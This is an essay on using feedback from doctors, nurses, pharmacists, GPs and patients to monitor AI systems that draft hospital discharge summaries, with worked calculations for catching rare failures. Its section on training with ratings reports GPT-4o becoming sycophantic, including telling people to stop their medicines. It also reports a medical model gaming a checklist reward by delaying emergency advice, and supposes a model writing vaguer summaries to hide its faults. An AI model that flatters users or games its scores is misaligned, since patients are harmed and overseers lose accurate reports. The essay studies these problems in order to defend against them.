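*Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* (Dai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) shows how serious this weakness can be. Doctors in a large American hospital system could comment in the app on any note that an AI scribe had drafted. They did so for 467 of 50,123 consultations (0.93%). Of the 470 doctors, 415 never commented, while one wrote 151 comments. Of the 390 comments related to safety, 72 concerned medication errors. Another 67 concerned sleep medicine, apparently because one sleep specialist commented so often. The comments are good evidence that the scribe makes errors, but they cannot show how often,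 or whether it is worse at sleep medicine than at anything else.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a voluntary framework for managing AI risks. Its *AI RMF Core* (2023) recommends that organisations give end users and affected communities a way to report problems and appeal outcomes, and include this feedback in their evaluation metrics. It also recommends that development teams regularly incorporate "adjudicated feedback", which implies that someone checks the feedback first. NIST does not specify who should check it, how many people should respond or what should trigger action. NIST is revising the framework, so these provisions may change.

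The State of Oregon's *Attachment E User Feedback* has a more practical test. Before continuing to use an AI tool, its owner should be able to promise that if someone flags an answer as wrong, "a human will actually see it, and repeated issues will change the system".

The most specific guidance for hospitals is *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare (RUAIH)*, published in September 2025 by the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI). The guidance recommends that hospitals monitor AI tools after deployment, set up a channel for telling suppliers about problems, and voluntarily report safety events to an independent organisation that does not reveal which hospital was involved. The monitoring provisions do not require hospitals to survey nurses or patients.

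The Joint Commission and CHAI also advise more frequent checks for tools that influence clinical decisions, while tools for administration or documentation "can be checked periodically". An AI system that drafts discharge summaries fits both descriptions, because it produces a document that a GP may rely on to decide which medicines a patient should keep taking.

The Joint Commission has since launched a voluntary certification for hospitals. Hackensack Meridian Health, a New Jersey network, announced in July 2026 that it was the first health system to earn it (*HMH Becomes First Health System to Earn Responsible Use of AI in*). The programme does not validate individual products, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Joint Commission launches voluntary AI certification program for healthcare organizations*. A certified hospital has shown that it has a monitoring process, but not that its discharge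 summaries are accurate.

Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) come closer to multisource feedback in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*. In their process, outside assessors interview everyone from an organisation's leaders to end users and affected communities. The researchers have tried it on a tool that tags business documents and another that allocates housing assistance. Interviews at a few points in a system's life could uncover problems with how people use it, but they are unlikely to catch a rare fault that appears after an update.

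### A scheme for discharge summaries

When a patient leaves hospital, the ward sends the patient's GP a discharge summary listing diagnoses, treatment, medicines and follow-up. Suppose an AI system drafts the summary and a hospital doctor signs it. At least five groups then know something about its quality, and each could answer different questions:

| Rater group | Questions |
|---|---|
| Doctor who signs the summary | Did you correct anything that could have harmed the patient? Did you have to add something important? |
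| Ward nurse | Did the summary contradict the care you gave or the advice you gave the patient? Was it ready when the patient left? |
| Hospital pharmacist | Did the medicine list differ from the prescription? Was the reason for any change missing? |
| GP or community nurse | Did you have to contact the hospital for missing information? Was it unclear who should arrange a test or appointment? |
| Patient or carer | Does the summary describe anything that did not happen? Are any medicines or allergies wrong? What will you do next, and when? |

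Raters would answer each question with "no concern", "some concern", "major concern" or "could not judge", except for the patient's last question, which needs no rating because a clinician can compare the answer with the actual plan. Any concern would need a comment, as on the TAB form, but one sentence should be enough. A busy nurse who had to write a paragraph might tick "no concern" instead.

The hospital's patient safety team would choose the raters, not the supplier or the manager who bought the system. Third-party nomination seemed to reveal more problems among doctors under investigation. Each week the team would draw summaries at random from the system's log and contact people who had handled them, so that one frequent commenter could not dominate the results. Anyone could still report a problem at any time through a separate button, but the team should count these reports separately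 because only the random sample can show how common a problem is.

A clinician with no stake in the purchase would then examine each concern alongside the AI draft, the signed summary, the patient's record and the software version. If the documents did not settle the matter, the clinician would telephone the rater. The hospital could agree on the following rules in advance:

- After one credible report of possible serious harm, staff correct the summary, warn the GP and patient the same day, and search recent summaries for the same fault. They suspend the affected function if they cannot rule out further harm.
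- After two confirmed reports of the same fault in different summaries, the hospital investigates and informs the supplier.
- The clinician records minor faults by version and ward, to show whether they become more common after an update.
- Reports that nobody can confirm or refute stay on file, because an event that only the patient saw may have left no other trace.

The clinician should also review a random selection of summaries about which nobody raised a concern, because nurses can't refer a failure they don't recognise. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) recommends this for AI judges (models that grade another system's output), which have the same limitation.

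### How many ratings a rare failure requires

In the GMC study, 15 colleagues or 34 patients were enough for a reliability of 0.70. Together, their 49 ratings could estimate average opinion reasonably well but would probably miss a rare failure.

If a failure affects a share p of summaries, the chance that n randomly chosen summaries include at least one is

1 − (1 − p)^n

For a failure in one of every 500 summaries, 49 ratings of different summaries have only a 9% chance of including one. Raising that chance to 95% takes about 1,500. Raters also have to notice the failure and report it. If they do so three times in ten, p falls from 0.002 to 0.0006 and the hospital needs about 5,000 ratings:

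| Ratings, each of a different summary | Chance that at least one contains the failure | Chance that at least one rater reports it |
|---|---|---|
| 49 | 9% | 3% |
| 500 | 63% | 26% |
| 1,500 | 95% | 59% |
| 5,000 | More than 99% | 95% |

The number of ratings needed for a 95% chance of at least one report is roughly three divided by the rate at which reports occur. If the hospital wanted two matching reports before investigating, it would need about 7,900 ratings for the same chance.

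The formula also shows that a small survey provides little reassurance. If none of the 49 raters reports a failure, the true reporting rate could still be as high as 6%. If raters notice three failures in ten, the fault could be present in as many as one summary in five.

Having several people rate the same summary uses ratings less efficiently. If five people each had an independent 30% chance of noticing the failure, they would catch it 83% of the time. The hospital would then need 1,800 summaries but about 9,000 ratings, compared with 5,000 when each person rates a different summary. But the groups notice different things, and a pharmacist may never see a problem that is obvious to the GP. As a compromise, the hospital could reasonably ask one or two groups about each summary and rotate them, so that every group covers many summaries over time.

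Relying on the report button alone would be much slower. If staff used it for only one in ten of the failures they noticed, the hospital would need about 50,000 summaries, roughly the number of consultations in the scribe study, for a 95% chance of receiving one report. Hospitals could reach that number sooner by pooling their results, provided they use the same version of the system and record faults the same way. The independent reporting that the Joint Commission and CHAI recommend could help them do this.

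### Comparing the raters with an expert audit

To find out whether the raters add anything, the hospital should have experts audit the same summaries without seeing the raters' concerns. Another clinician would check each failure reported by the raters or the experts and decide which reports describe the same failure.

Suppose the audit finds 40 real failures, the raters find 30, and ten appear on both lists. Together they have found 60 different failures, including 20 that the experts missed. Comparing the two lists also gives an estimate of how many failures neither source found. The raters caught ten of the experts' 40, or a quarter. If they caught a quarter of all failures, their 30 imply a total of 120:

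total = audit findings × rater findings / findings on both lists = 40 × 30 / 10 = 120

By this estimate, 60 failures went unseen. Ecologists use the same method to estimate animal populations. They catch, mark and release some animals, then count how many in a second catch have marks.

With only ten matches, the estimate is imprecise. A standard small-sample correction to the formula gives a total of about 115, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 70 to 160, so the number of unseen failures could be anywhere from about 10 to 100.

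The calculation assumes that the two sources are independent, meaning that raters are equally likely to notice a failure whether or not the experts find it. This is doubtful for discharge summaries. Both sources are likely to find conspicuous mistakes, which increases the overlap and makes the estimated total too low. If experts mostly find wrong facts while nurses mostly find workflow problems, the overlap will be small and the estimate too high.

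For example, suppose there are 120 failures, 60 factual and 60 workflow. The experts find 36 factual ones and four workflow ones, while the raters find six and 24. Even if the sources are independent within each type, the expected overlap is only about five, and the formula gives a total of about 230 instead of 120. Estimating each type separately would fix this, but the hospital would need many more failures for a stable result. The estimate also excludes failures that neither source could ever detect.

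The 20 failures that only the raters found do not depend on this assumption, but they need a fair comparison, because almost any second search will find something the first one missed. The hospital should therefore commission a second expert audit. If the second expert also finds 40 failures, and 30 of them were already on the first list, the second audit adds ten. The raters' 20 would then be evidence that they contribute more than a second expert audit does.

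The hospital should also vary what the experts can see. Some could read only the summary, and others the full record. If experts with the full record find most of the 20 failures that the raters found, giving auditors more information may be a cheaper remedy than surveying hundreds of people.

### A trial with planted errors

In live care, nobody has a complete list of failures, so sensitivity is always an estimate. Researchers can measure it directly by planting errors in a test copy of the record system with fictional patients. They should never do this in real records, because somebody might act on an error before the researchers correct it.

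A trial might use 600 fictional discharges, 60 of them with one planted error. The errors should resemble confirmed failures from real use, such as a missing allergy, a test recorded as done when it was only planned, or a summary that arrives after the patient has left. Nurses, pharmacists, GPs and experts would each work with the documents they normally have. People playing patients would first watch or act out the hospital stay, to gain the first-hand knowledge that makes real patients' feedback useful.

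Suppose the nurses flag 18 of the 60 errors and raise concerns about 27 of the 540 clean discharges. Their sensitivity is 30% (95% confidence interval about 20% to 43%), and their false alarm rate is 5%. The most useful result is which raters find which kinds of error, and an average over all kinds could hide it. With only 12 errors of each kind, the margin on a sensitivity of 30% would be about 26 percentage points either way, so a trial that compares kinds of error would need several times as many errors.

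Researchers could also randomly assign raters to the concern form or a five-point satisfaction scale. If both groups found the same errors, the extra work of writing and reading comments would be hard to justify.

The setting could distort the results in either direction. Participants who know they are in a test may look harder than they would at the end of a night shift. Keeping errors to one summary in ten reduces this effect, although real serious errors may be much rarer. Participants may also skim because no real patient is at risk. A trial can therefore compare rater groups and forms quite well, but the hospital shouldn't assume the same sensitivity on its wards.

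### Whether feedback leads to improvement

Finding a failure helps patients only if someone corrects it, and even for doctors there is little evidence that MSF improves performance. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of multisource feedback in improving the professional practice* (Ferguson, Wakeling and Bowie, 2014) reviewed 16 studies, 15 of which relied on doctors' own accounts of what they had changed or planned to change. In one study of 356 participants, 42% intended to change how they communicated with patients, but the researchers did not check whether they did.

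The exception was a randomised trial by Brinkman and colleagues. Eighteen paediatricians assessed themselves, received a report of ratings from parents and nurses, and set goals in a coaching session. A control group of 18 did not take part. The feedback group improved more in communication with patients and families (by 35%, 95% confidence interval 11% to 58%), in completing tasks on time (30%, 8% to 53%) and in responsibility and accountability (26%, 3% to 49%). Ferguson and colleagues point out that the intervals are wide and that the feedback might not have worked without the coaching.

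They also found that doctors were more likely to accept and use feedback if someone helped them interpret it, if it included written comments, and if they considered the raters knowledgeable and credible. Some of this probably applies to a software supplier. An engineer can do little with an average score of 3.8 out of 5, but may be able to fix a fault if the report includes the draft and an explanation of what was wrong with it.

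It is easier to test whether software has improved than whether a doctor has, because the supplier can run the new version on the same patient records that caused the fault, while a doctor's past consultation cannot be repeated. Passing those old cases is not enough, because the supplier has already seen them. Abou Mrad and colleagues recommend comparing the old and new versions on cases not used in development, with assessors who do not know which version they are judging. Once the results guide revisions, those cases are no longer an independent test, and the hospital needs new ones.

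### When ratings become a training signal

A developer can also train the model to produce more of what people rate highly. This is riskier than fixing the faults raters describe, because the model may learn to please them without becoming more accurate.

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Users complained online that the new version encouraged people to stop taking their medicines and validated conspiracy theories, as Dai, Raji and colleagues recount. OpenAI withdrew the update about a week later. It later explained that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway, partly because people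 who tried it seemed to like it.

OpenAI had changed several things at once, so the episode does not show how much the ratings contributed. Still, user feedback appears to have helped cause the problem and then expose it. A thumbs-up recorded that someone liked an answer, and people often prefer agreeable ones. The later complaints included examples of the model's answers, which other people could read and judge.

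Those complaints spread because the behaviour affected many kinds of users and the examples were funny or shocking. Most faults, such as a discharge summary system regularly omitting one ward's follow-up appointments, will not attract the same attention, so the hospital has to look for them itself.

If a supplier trained that system to minimise concern ratings, it might learn to write vaguer summaries, because nurses can overlook a missing statement more easily than a false one. Abou Mrad and colleagues describe a similar failure in a medical consultation model that earned points for each checklist item. It learned to delay the decisive instruction, such as calling emergency services, and recover the points with extra advice. On doctors' criteria that were not used in training, its answers were less appropriate than the untrained model's. Its points did not come from users, but any incomplete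 score can create the same problem.

A supplier can run into this problem without retraining the model, by trying 20 sets of instructions and keeping the set that draws the fewest concerns. The hospital's contract could let the supplier use confirmed descriptions of faults but forbid it to train on the ratings or to select versions by ratings alone. Independent audits would still be necessary, because a fall in concerns could mean either that the summaries are better or that their faults are harder to see.

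### Costs and survey fatigue

If each rating takes two minutes, 5,000 ratings take about 167 hours. If 5% of them raise a concern and the clinician spends 15 minutes on each concern, that adds about 63 hours, for a total of about 230.

An expert who reads the full record might need 20 minutes per summary. If experts notice seven in ten of the rare failures, they need to read about 2,140 summaries for the same 95% chance of finding one, which takes about 710 hours. On these invented figures, using raters would take about a third as much time. But if the raters noticed only one failure in 20 instead of three in ten, the hospital would need about 30,000 ratings, which would take 1,000 hours, plus the time to examine the concerns they raised. It would therefore be sensible to run the trial with planted errors before paying for a permanent scheme.

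The 230 hours would produce about 250 concerns, of which only three, on average, would report the one-in-500 failure. Some of the others would describe more common faults, and some would be mistaken. If few of these were useful, the hospital could spend the money better on audits.

The burden on each person can be modest. If patients and GPs supply 2,000 of the 5,000 ratings, 300 hospital staff need to supply ten each over the year. At a 50% response rate, each would receive about 20 requests. The hospital should cap the number of requests per person, because a random draw could otherwise select the same pharmacist every week. It should also tell people what happened to their reports. Many nurses in the Colorado survey doubted that anyone acted on their reports, and nurses who doubt this have little reason to keep answering.

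Tired raters may keep replying but tick "no concern" without thinking, so the response rate does not always reveal fatigue. The random reviews of summaries without concerns can show whether raters are missing more than they used to. If they are, the hospital should shorten the questionnaire before asking for ratings on fewer summaries, because the chance of catching a rare failure depends on how many different summaries people rate.
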